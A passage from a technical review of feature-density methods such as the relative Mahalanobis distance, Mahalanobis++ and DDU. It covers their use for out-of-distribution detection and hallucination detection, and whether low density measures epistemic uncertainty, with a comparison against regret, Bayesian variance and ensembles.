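Density did worse than softmax confidence in the network without pretraining and better in all the others. The gain varied a lot, and the pretrained ResNet-50 was far behind the ViT. Pretraining with labels also helped. Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning one ViT early, so that it was only as accurate as the ViT pretrained without labels, and its density still scored 93.1%.

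The CIFAR-10 images may not have been very unfamiliar to the ViT. ImageNet-21k has categories for cats, ships and trucks, so the model had already learned to recognise them before it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The result shows that density can detect classes missing from the fine-tuning data, but it is weaker evidence that density can detect classes also missing from the pretraining data.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

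To find out why the Wide-ResNet's density did so badly, Ren, Fort and colleagues split the squared Mahalanobis distance into contributions from each principal direction of the covariance matrix. In the 120 directions with the most variance, CIFAR-10 images lay farther out than CIFAR-100 images. The two datasets looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions supplied much of the total distance and obscured the difference.

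Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance from the first:

RMD(x) = min_k [ MD_k(z) − MD_0(z) ]

Here MD_k is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class k, using the shared covariance matrix. MD_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training features, regardless of class. High values mark an input as OOD.

The score is equivalent to a likelihood ratio. If p_k and p_0 are the densities of the two Gaussians, then max_k [log p_k(z) − log p_0(z)] equals −½ RMD(x) plus a constant. An input therefore counts as familiar if the Gaussian for some class fits its features much better than the Gaussian for the whole training set does.

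We can see the effect in the earlier example with two measurements. Within each class, both measurements have variance 1. The class means are −2 and +2 for x₁, and both are 0 for x₂. The Gaussian for all the data therefore has variance 5 along x₁ and 1 along x₂.

| Input | Nearest class, MD_k | All data, MD_0 | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (2, 3) | 9 | 9.8 | −0.8 |
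| (5, 0) | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 20) | 400 | 400.8 | −0.8 |

The ordinary distance is the same for (2, 3) and (5, 0). The relative distance ignores x₂, which doesn't help to tell the classes apart, and so ranks (5, 0) as less familiar. With hundreds of directions like x₂, cancelling them removes a lot of noise. But the point in the last row, (2, 20), is an extreme outlier, and it gets the same score as a typical member of the second class. The relative distance suits near-OOD inputs, which probably differ from the known classes in the ways those classes differ from each other, but it can miss an input that is strange in some other way.

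With the Wide-ResNet, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, just above that of softmax confidence. On a benchmark of genomic sequences, the AUROC rose from 53.1% to 69.0%. Ren, Fort and colleagues also tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on requests that users might make to an assistant, some of which fit no known category. Without fine-tuning, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0%.

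Fine-tuning removed most of the relative distance's advantage. After fine-tuning, BERT scored 97.9% with the ordinary distance and 97.6% with the relative one, and ViT also did slightly better with the ordinary distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning deletes features unrelated to the classes, which leaves little for the relative distance to cancel. The exception was genomics, where the relative distance still led by 16 points.

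### The length of the feature vector

Good features don't guarantee a good density estimate, because the Gaussians may fit them badly. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two pretrained transformers on NINCO, the hand-checked set of images that show no ImageNet object. For each model, they set the Mahalanobis distance threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images. The threshold also accepted 31.3% of the NINCO images with one ViT and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier.

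They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class is Gaussian in a high-dimensional space, its vectors should all have nearly the same length. The lengths of SwinV2-B's vectors varied much more, within and between classes, and some classes were much more spread out than others. A shared covariance matrix averages these spreads. For SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they came from ImageNet, so the distance failed to flag many unfamiliar images.

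This reverses the effect that Pearce and colleagues described for softmax classifiers, where short feature vectors lower confidence and so help detection. It also explains why the Mahalanobis distance often accepted plain black images, which produce little activity in the network and hence short feature vectors.

Müller and Hein fix this by dividing every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, and doing the same with each new input. The network needs no retraining. The table gives the percentage of NINCO images that passed, so lower is better.

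| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.0% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | No | 62.9% | 58.9% | 44.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Yes | 41.4% | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| SwinV2-B | No | 69.5% | 63.3% | 52.2% |
| SwinV2-B | Yes | 48.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B, trained with heavy augmentation | Yes | 56.8% | 31.3% | 35.7% |

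Normalisation helped all of these networks except the last, whose feature lengths already roughly matched those expected under a Gaussian. Across 44 networks and five foreign datasets, it lowered the average error from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence, and it improved on the ordinary distance in 41 of the networks. In a separate test of SwinV2-B on 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise, the ordinary distance failed on 10 kinds and the normalised distance on none.

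The ResNet-50 row may help explain why DDU did much worse than softmax on near-OOD images for ImageNet. With a single covariance matrix for all classes, density beat softmax confidence on NINCO even before normalisation. This fits the suspicion that DDU did badly because it used a separate, singular matrix for each class, though the ResNet-50 weights and the metric differ from those in the *probly* benchmark. Müller and Hein also say that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures like DDU's on ImageNet without changing the training had so far failed.

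It is less clear that detection improves because the Gaussian fits better. Li, Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's ImageNet features with the identity matrix. This worsened the fit and lowered the likelihood of the ImageNet data. Yet for this network, detection of out-of-distribution images improved at every step.

### More scale

If pretraining helps this much, enough of it might solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues tested twelve networks of increasing size, up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Their foreign dataset was ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from ImageNet-21k classes that are not among the thousand in ImageNet-1k.

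Results improved slowly as the networks got larger. Even with the largest network, the oracle, a linear classifier trained with access to the foreign examples, fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that no score computed from the features could remove this error. This claim is again too strong, because the oracle tests only linear classifiers.

A second result doesn't depend on that claim. For every network, the best of six practical scores, which included the Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and softmax confidence, performed worse than the oracle. As with the smaller networks, using the foreign data to choose the principal directions closed much of the gap. The relative distance, which is meant to suppress useless directions, brought little or no improvement for the vision transformers.

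Li, Lu and colleagues also plotted softmax confidence for 54 networks and found a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD among those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, though their classification accuracy barely changed. They attribute the jump to overlap, because ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21k and these networks had already trained on such images. Pretraining therefore improves a detector partly by making fewer of the test images unfamiliar. The same overlap could also explain the 96% on CIFAR-10, and perhaps some of the gains on NINCO.

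### What takes the place of the class?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it is technically a classifier over tokens. But fitting a Gaussian for each token in the vocabulary would help little in judging whether a document is unusual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) instead treated the whole task as one class. They averaged the network's final-layer vectors over all the input tokens to get one vector per document, and did the same for the output. They fitted one Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the training outputs.

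With only one class, the Gaussian for "all the data" has to be fitted to other data, so they used C4, a large collection of English web pages. The relative distance therefore compares how well a document fits the task with how well it fits English web text in general.

The main test used PEGASUS, a summarisation model, fine-tuned on BBC news articles. When given CNN articles, it sometimes failed by producing the summary "All images are copyrighted". The baseline was perplexity, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens it produces. The table gives AUROCs.

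| Foreign documents | Perplexity | Input distance | Relative input distance | Relative output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Perplexity did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while density did well on everything. Ren, Luo and colleagues also trained a discriminative classifier, a logistic regression, to tell the BBC vectors from the web vectors. It did even better than density on the news, and its output score detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 98.9%. So when there is a background dataset, a classifier can measure familiarity too. The density ratio did have one advantage. It gave news from other publishers scores between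 those of BBC articles and dialogues, whereas the logistic regression gave most out-of-domain documents similar scores.

In translation, the relative distance failed to detect legal texts, with an AUROC of 38.9% for inputs. These texts shared many words with the training data, and the model translated them well, so missing them did no harm. This suggests that detecting documents that differ from the training data may be the wrong goal.

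Ren, Luo and colleagues therefore also tested selective generation, in which the system withholds outputs likely to be bad. People rated 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets, on a scale from 1 to 5. The next table gives Kendall's τ between each score and the ratings. Kendall's τ is 1 if the two rank the summaries identically and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
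|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, density was almost no help in identifying good summaries. It did well on the mixture, probably because the model wrote worse summaries for unfamiliar kinds of document. The combined score adds the percentile ranks of perplexity and density so that neither dominates, since density would dominate a plain sum. Ren, Luo and colleagues follow Mukhoti and colleagues in interpreting perplexity as measuring aleatoric uncertainty and density as measuring epistemic uncertainty.

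Work on detecting unfamiliar documents continues. *AP-OOD* (2026) also deals with summarisation and translation, but uses information from individual tokens.

### Wrong answers

A general-purpose chatbot lacks the obvious training distribution of a model fine-tuned on BBC articles. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points out that the training data are vast and developers often don't disclose them, so it is unclear what would count as OOD. For this reason, it tested its measure of epistemic uncertainty on image classifiers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that estimating the statistics of such training data is impractical.

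Several researchers instead try to detect wrong answers, which is a different task from detecting unusual inputs. A model can give a false answer to an ordinary question about a common misconception, and it may handle an oddly worded request correctly.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, built their density from correct answers:

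1. Run the model on a set of training questions and keep the answers that pass a check for correctness.
2. At each layer of the network, fit one Gaussian to the vectors of all the tokens in those answers.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's Mahalanobis distance at each layer, then average over the tokens to get one number per layer.
4. Feed these numbers, after compressing them to ten, into a linear regression trained to predict the quality of an answer.

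Averaging the distances works much better than averaging the vectors first, which is what Ren, Luo and colleagues did. On most datasets, scores based on averaged vectors ranked answers about as well as random numbers would. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens whose deviations in some direction are independent with standard deviation 1, and one false word adds 10 to one of them. The average deviation shifts by 0.1, which is one standard deviation of that average. The average squared deviation rises by about 1, which is seven of its standard deviations.

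They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets of summaries and questions. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for Llama on six of the question sets. This ratio is 0 if rejecting the most uncertain answers first is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 if the ranking is perfect. SAR samples five answers and compares them, and SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on the model's internal vectors. The density columns use the relative distance.

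| Dataset | Answer probability | SAR | SAPLMA | Density | Density and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQUAD (medicine) | 0.356 | 0.192 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
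| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.284 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

Density alone beat the answer's probability on three of the six. It is mainly useful as a supplement to that probability, especially on MMLU, where combining the two did far better than using either alone. Density also added only 5% to 8% to the running time, while the methods that sample several answers added at least 315%.

The method depends heavily on its labels. Restricting the Gaussians to correct answers raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combined method on other datasets and tested it on a new one, its score fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA and from 0.575 to 0.304 on MedQUAD. The answer's probability, which needs no training, does better on both. A different rule for combining the two scores reached 0.283 and 0.355, but this only matches the probability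 alone. A detector of this kind is therefore least reliable on unfamiliar questions, where a measure of epistemic uncertainty would be most useful.

Most later methods are also meant to detect wrong answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes the ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distances among its estimators, fitted separately for each task. It first averages the vectors over the answer, a design that performed very poorly for Vazhentsev and colleagues. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) fits a more flexible density to the model's internal vectors and treats a sudden drop in density as the sign of a false statement. Part of its training objective uses labelled examples to push false statements into low-density regions, so their low density isn't evidence that false statements are naturally rare in the model's feature space.

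## Is low feature density the same thing as epistemic uncertainty?

Low feature density is not, in general, the same thing as epistemic uncertainty. For a fixed training set, density and Bayesian measures of epistemic uncertainty can rank inputs in the same order, but they respond differently to more data. A classifier can also make avoidable errors where density is high. Much of the dispute is about definitions, since epistemic uncertainty can mean unfamiliarity with the input, doubt about which model is right, or the error that a better-informed model would avoid.

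### Definitions that favour density

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, split the joint density p(x,y) into p(y|x), which they link to aleatoric uncertainty, and p(x), which they link to epistemic uncertainty. For a classifier of cows and camels, a blurry photograph of either animal causes aleatoric uncertainty, and one of a screwdriver causes epistemic uncertainty. They call epistemic uncertainty an "unsupervised quantity" because p(x) does not involve labels.

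If we accept this definition, low input density is epistemic uncertainty, and the only open question is how well feature density approximates it. But the definition also implies, oddly, that a larger sample from the same source doesn't reduce epistemic uncertainty, because p(x) is a property of the source. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz say that collecting data around x reduces epistemic uncertainty, but p(x) changes only if someone deliberately looks for more inputs like x.

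Mukhoti and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty at an input x as high when x is new and lower once x is added to the training set and the model is updated. An input far from the training features has low density, and adding it to the training set should raise the density there. They therefore treat low feature density as a proxy for high epistemic uncertainty, provided the network keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones in feature space.

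Many quantities fit this description, including a lookup table that gives 1 for new inputs and 0 for old ones. GDA fits it rather badly. Suppose a class has 5,000 examples and a single feature z with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density at z = 10 is −50.9. Adding one example there and refitting the Gaussian raises it only to −49.9, whereas a typical example has a log density of about −1.4. Retraining the network might move the new example closer to its class, and many more such examples would widen the Gaussian. But in a density model that places a small bump on every training example, the density at z = 10 would rise much more after a single example.

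### Growing the training set

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether density rises as a network is trained on more data. They trained a spectrally normalised ResNet-18 and an ensemble of five networks on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the test images.

| Training data | Log density | Ensemble mutual information | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
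| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 | 0.74 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 | 0.66 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | −1,279 | 0.029 | 0.83 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | −1,715 | 0.457 | 0.32 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | −1,290 | 0.225 | 0.23 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | −325 | 0.048 | 0.27 |

Density rose and mutual information fell on both datasets, while softmax entropy showed no consistent trend. The correlation between negative log density and mutual information was 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10, but each correlation was calculated from only three training-set sizes.

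The result supports density less than it appears to. The test images come from the same source as the training images, and how common they are doesn't depend on the number of training examples. In a fixed feature space, a perfect density model would give them the same average log density in every row. The rise must therefore come from better density estimates or from changes in the features.

Estimation error and differences between feature spaces probably both contributed to the 965-point rise in average log density between 20% and all of CIFAR-10. If each class's 512 features were exactly Gaussian, errors in the estimated means and covariances would lower the average log density of new images by about 190 with 1,000 examples per class (20% of the dataset) and by about 16 with 5,000 (all of it). That difference would explain about 170 points of the rise. A new network was also trained for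 each dataset size, so the feature spaces differ. Halving all 512 features would raise the log density by 355 without making any image more familiar.

### Where density and Bayesian uncertainty meet

Bayesian linear regression has exact formulas for both quantities. Suppose y = wz + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the feature z has mean 0 and variance 1. With a weak prior and n training examples, the posterior variance of the weight w is about 1/n. The prediction at z is wz, so its variance is about z²/n. If z is also normally distributed, we can compare this variance with the density at z = 3.

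| Training examples | Variance of the prediction | Mutual information | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.043 nats | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.00045 nats | 0.0044 |

A hundred times as much data removes 99% of the variance, but inputs near z = 3 stay just as rare. A density threshold set to flag the rarest 1% of familiar inputs will keep flagging about 1% of them, however well the model learns to handle them.

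The two measures do rank inputs in the same order. With several centred features whose covariance matrix is Σ, the variance of the prediction is about zᵀΣ⁻¹z/n, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean divided by n. The log density of a single Gaussian is a constant minus half the same squared distance. For a fixed training set, the input with the lower density therefore always has the more uncertain prediction.

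This agreement depends on the features forming one Gaussian cluster. Suppose instead that z comes from the two equally common Gaussians with means −2 and +2, and that the regression line also has an adjustable intercept. The variance of the prediction is then about (1 + z²/5)/n, which is 1/n at z = 0 and 1.8/n at z = 2. The prediction is more certain at z = 0, even though the density is only 0.054 there and 0.20 at z = 2, because data on both sides of z = 0 constrain the line.

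That certainty is justified if the true relationship is a straight line, but we should be less certain at z = 0 if the relationship might bend between the clusters. Low density therefore leads to epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that the model can't learn about an input from examples elsewhere.

### Multiplying density by a count

The opposite extreme is a model that uses only nearby examples to estimate the class frequencies at a point z. For example, we could divide the feature axis into narrow bins of width h and estimate the frequencies separately in each. With n examples and feature density q(z), the bin around z receives about n·h·q(z) examples, so if a class has true frequency p there, its estimated frequency has a variance of roughly p(1 − p)/(n·h·q(z)). In this model, epistemic uncertainty does depend on density, but only through the product of density and the number of examples.

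Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network use such a product as their count of evidence. For a class whose feature has a standard normal distribution, Posterior Network's formula gives 0.44 pseudo-observations at z = 3 with 100 examples and 44 with 10,000. The evidence grows with the data, which corrects the main fault of plain density in the regression example.

The correction is too strong if the model can generalise. At z = 10, even 10,000 examples give only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ pseudo-observations, so the prediction falls back on the prior, while the regression line's prediction has a variance of only 0.01. Which prediction is better depends on whether the straight line still holds at z = 10, and we can't tell that from the training data.

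OOD detection benchmarks mostly can't distinguish density from density times a count n, because multiplying every density by the same n leaves the ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

### The argument from unlimited data

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for OOD detection. With unlimited training data, the posterior distribution over a model's weights shrinks to a point and the model's epistemic uncertainty disappears. OOD inputs would still exist, but a detector that relied on epistemic uncertainty would no longer find them.

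They illustrated this with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, fitted to features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a classifier with a single fixed set of weights.

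The argument works well for a linear classifier, whose weights determine its predictions everywhere. It is weaker for flexible models, because unlimited familiar data determine the label probabilities only where familiar inputs occur. A model that could take any value elsewhere would stay uncertain there. Neural networks would behave this way if networks that agree on familiar inputs can still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

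Even so, the linear example shows that detecting OOD inputs is not always the same as measuring epistemic uncertainty. Feature density doesn't vanish with more data, so it is better suited to finding foreign inputs than to measuring what the model has yet to learn. This also weakens the evidence for density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because most of it consists of AUROCs on foreign images, which test only OOD detection.

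### Density and density ratios

Li, Lu and colleagues also argue that density is the wrong quantity for OOD detection itself. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign are proportional to

p(x|foreign) / p(x|familiar)

An input's density among familiar inputs is only the denominator of the ratio that compares its density among foreign inputs with its density among familiar ones. An input that is rare among familiar inputs may be even rarer among foreign ones, and a common one may be even more common there.

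In their example, familiar and foreign inputs are normally distributed with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855. This score wrongly treats inputs far below zero as suspicious, although they are almost certainly familiar. Scoring by the ratio, which increases with x, gives 0.921. A Gaussian wrongly centred at −3 gives almost exactly the same AUROC as the ratio, even though it fits the familiar data very badly.

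The badly fitted Gaussian has the higher AUROC only because its error happens to point away from the foreign inputs. If the foreign inputs' mean were −2, its AUROC would drop to 0.08, while the true density's would still be 0.855. Someone who doesn't know where foreign inputs will fall therefore has a good reason to use the true density. It gives the same ranking as the ratio if foreign inputs are spread evenly over the feature space, which is a fairly neutral assumption.

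The same conflict between fit and detection appeared with real features. Moving the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features towards the identity improved detection, even though it worsened the fit. Li, Lu and colleagues also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on celebrity faces. The flows that assigned higher likelihoods to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

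These results are evidence that a better density model is not automatically a better detector. They are weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because the measure of success was again AUROC on foreign images. The covariance result may also have a statistical cause, because moving the matrix towards the identity limits the effect of badly estimated small variances.

### Epistemic uncertainty as regret

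Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use a definition that researchers can test without foreign images. The regret at an input is the expected loss of the model's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction. Write p(y|x) for the true label probabilities and p̂(y|x) for the model's. With the log loss, which is −log p̂(y|x) for the correct label, the regret is

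R(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p̂(y|x)]

Suppose an image is truly ambiguous, with an even chance of "cat" or "dog", and the model predicts 50% for each. Its expected loss is 0.69 nats, but no prediction could do better, so its regret is zero. If the image is certainly a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the expected loss is lower, at 0.60 nats, but all of it is regret. Regret also depends on the choice of loss. Under the 0/1 loss, which counts only wrong class labels, the regret in the second case is also zero because the model still picks "cat".

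If a Bayesian model's distribution over weights is correct, the mutual information between the weights and the label at a given input equals the model's expected log-loss regret at that input.

Density has no such connection. In the example with class means of −2 and +2, a classifier that has learned the correct log-odds has no regret at x = 20, although the density there is about 10⁻⁷¹. Regret can also be high where density is high. Suppose the true curve is y = z², z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and we fit a straight line to unlimited data. The best line is flat at y = 1. Its squared error relative to the true curve is 1 at z = 0, where density is highest, and 0 at z = 1, where density is lower. Posterior variance does not capture this regret either, because it shrinks to zero while the line remains wrong.

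### Testing density against regret

Computing regret requires the true label probabilities, which ordinary datasets don't contain. Paplhám and colleagues estimated them from CIFAR-10H, which provides about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared fourteen methods from the *probly* library, all using ResNet-18 networks trained on one label per image.

For each method, they rejected the most uncertain images first and measured the average regret of the remaining images at every rejection rate. They then averaged these values and rescaled the result so that 0 is the ideal ordering and 1 is a random one. The table compares this measure with AUROC for six of the methods. The Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. SWAG averages networks sampled around the final stage of training.

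| Method | AUROC, near / far OOD | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier loss | Regret, 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU density | 0.899 / 0.935 | 0.438 | 0.168 | 0.089 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.902 / 0.929 | 0.478 | 0.163 | 0.347 |
| Evidential network | 0.861 / 0.891 | 0.153 | 0.264 | 0.093 |
| SWAG | 0.822 / 0.836 | 0.246 | 0.145 | 0.173 |
| SNGP | 0.816 / 0.852 | 0.370 | 0.238 | 0.888 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.256 / 0.219 | 1.858 | 1.820 | 2.862 |

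Methods that did well at OOD detection did not reliably do well at finding regret. Under the log loss, the rank correlation between the two tasks across the fourteen methods was 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images. SWAG ranked second at finding regret but eleventh and twelfth at OOD detection.

Even these small correlations depend on the Natural Posterior Network, which came last on both tasks. It did much worse than random ordering, and its scores look inverted, as in the *probly* benchmark. Removing it from the published ranks lowers the correlations to about −0.03 and −0.20.

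With so few methods, though, the correlations are imprecise, and a moderate positive relationship is still possible. They were higher under the other two losses, between 0.22 and 0.53. On DCIC, a group of datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species with several labels per image, the median correlation was 0.21. On APPA-REAL, where people guessed the ages of faces, it was 0.64 for near-OOD images and 0.47 for far-OOD images. The relationship is therefore weak on CIFAR-10H but sometimes present.

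DDU ordered regret slightly better than the ensemble under the log loss, about equally well under the Brier loss and much better under the 0/1 loss, where it ranked first. Its density also ordered regret better than its softmax entropy under the log loss (0.438 against 0.520, where lower is better), whereas in each of the other thirteen methods the aleatoric estimate did at least as well as the epistemic one. These results support DDU's claim more directly than its AUROCs do, because every test image is an ordinary CIFAR-10 image.

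The comparison measures how well each method ranks its own predictions by regret, not how large that regret is. The evidential network had the best ranking under the log loss, but the highest average regret of all fourteen methods before rescaling (0.814, against 0.156 for DDU and 0.136 for the ensemble). Its aleatoric and epistemic estimates also had a rank correlation of 0.999, so it ranked predictions well by regret without separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

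CIFAR-10H is not ideal for separating regret from expected log loss. Regret made up about 69% of the expected log loss there, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.99 across images. Finding inputs with high regret was therefore nearly the same task as finding inputs with high expected loss, and the method rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.96. This correlation fell to 0.25 on Treeversity#6, one of the DCIC datasets, when the networks learned from the full distribution of human labels.

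The regret test also leaves out the inputs DDU was mainly designed for. A photograph of a house number has no correct label among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the regret of calling it a truck is undefined. Regret measures how well a method finds avoidable errors on ordinary images, while AUROC measures how well it flags images like the house number, so a good score on one can't show that the method would do well on the other.

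### What active learning measures

Active learning can't replace the regret test either. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.18, and DDU ranked thirteenth of fourteen in active learning, although the *probly* benchmark had found it competitive with most methods on the same dataset.

Paplhám and colleagues also used the true regret to select images for labeling, which is possible on DCIC and APPA-REAL. Selecting by standard scores from the same network, such as softmax entropy, generally yielded more useful labels than selecting by true regret. On DCIC, selecting by true regret did about as well as random selection or worse.

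Regret concerns the model's current error at one input, while the aim of active learning is to choose labels that improve predictions across the whole test distribution. A strange image may have high regret, but labelling it may barely improve the network's predictions on other images. The best image to label next is the one with the largest expected error reduction, which is the average fall in the model's error after retraining with that image. Computing this exactly would require retraining the network for every possible label of every candidate image.

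Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they could calculate the best score for each task exactly. It had a region where the curve oscillates quickly, one with few training points and one with a lot of noise. For each task, they selected the 20% of inputs with the highest scores. The overlap between any two selections (the number of inputs in both divided by the number in at least one) never exceeded 0.35. Because the scores were exact, estimation error can't explain the disagreement. But they designed the problem to make the tasks differ, so it doesn't show how often they differ in practice.

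### Using both estimates

DDU's two scores may still be more useful together than apart. Suppose that a system may reject inputs, and that its operators want to limit both the expected loss and the regret on those it accepts. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule, under mild conditions, accepts x when

(1 − λ)A(x) + λR(x) ≤ τ

Here A(x), the expected loss of the best possible prediction, represents aleatoric uncertainty. R(x) is the regret, and τ is a threshold. The weight λ ranges from ½, where the rule depends on total expected loss, to 1, where it depends on regret alone.

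They measured how far each method fell short of the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10H, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. DDU's gap was 0.318 with the better of its two scores. The best weighted sum of density and entropy reduced it by 17%, to 0.264. Combining the ensemble's two estimates reduced its gap by only 2.6%, to 0.262. DDU's two scores therefore complement each other more than the ensemble's do, but combining them only brings DDU roughly level with the ensemble.

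The 17% is also optimistic, because the researchers chose the weights on the test images. Before combining the scores, they divided each by its standard deviation so that density would not dominate the sum. On most of the other datasets, combining DDU's scores reduced the gap by only 4% to 8%.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz proposed a practical method for combining such scores without foreign data. They criticise methods that reject every input above an epistemic threshold, as DDU does, because these may reject unusual inputs that are easy to classify. Their method takes the 5% of validation images with the highest epistemic scores and relabels them as an extra "unknown" class. It then learns to convert the epistemic score into a logit for that class, which enters the same softmax as the ordinary logits. An unusual image can still receive a known label if the evidence for that label is strong enough.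 They report better results than the threshold rule on several ImageNet benchmarks.

### What ensembles leave out

Mukhoti and colleagues used the mutual information of an ensemble as a reference when they tested density on growing datasets. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that ensembles measure only part of epistemic uncertainty themselves. They list five sources:

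- approximation error, when no model of the chosen type can match the truth;
- estimation bias, when limited data and regularisation push predictions consistently in one direction;
- data uncertainty, when another training sample would have given different predictions;
- procedural uncertainty, when another random start would have done so;
- distributional uncertainty, when the inputs in use come from a different source than the training data.

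The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty. To measure the uncertainty this misses, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 separate samples from an artificial regression problem, with ten random starts for each sample. The predictions varied more across these networks than within a standard ensemble.

Bias caused a different error where the true curve oscillated quickly. All the ensemble members smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, and their agreement made the epistemic estimate too low. The networks' estimates of noise in the data also included these consistent errors, which made the aleatoric estimate too high.

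Jiménez and colleagues say that distance-based methods such as the Mahalanobis distance capture a form of distributional uncertainty, but do not correct for bias or separate data uncertainty from procedural uncertainty. On this account, feature density and ensemble disagreement measure different parts of epistemic uncertainty, and neither can be used as the standard for judging the other. A strong correlation between them, as in the growing-data test, would not show that either measures all of epistemic uncertainty.

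They recommend treating current epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. This makes sense for an ensemble's variance, which is in the same units as the squared prediction error, but not for a log density such as −325, which isn't in those units.

### Defining uncertainty by the decision

According to Paplhám and colleagues, Bickford Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that uncertainty should be defined by the decision it informs. Paplhám and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about evaluation and ask researchers to state which decision an epistemic estimate is meant to support.

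Whether feature density is the right measure depends on what it is used for. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner whose images all have slightly unusual features, but the existing classifier still reads them correctly. A detector based on feature density would flag nearly every scan. That is the right result if the hospital wants to know whether its images have changed. But if it is deciding which scans to send to a radiologist, the same flags would waste the radiologist's time. For that decision, the hospital needs to know how much a radiologist's reading would reduce the expected loss, and it can't work that out from density alone.
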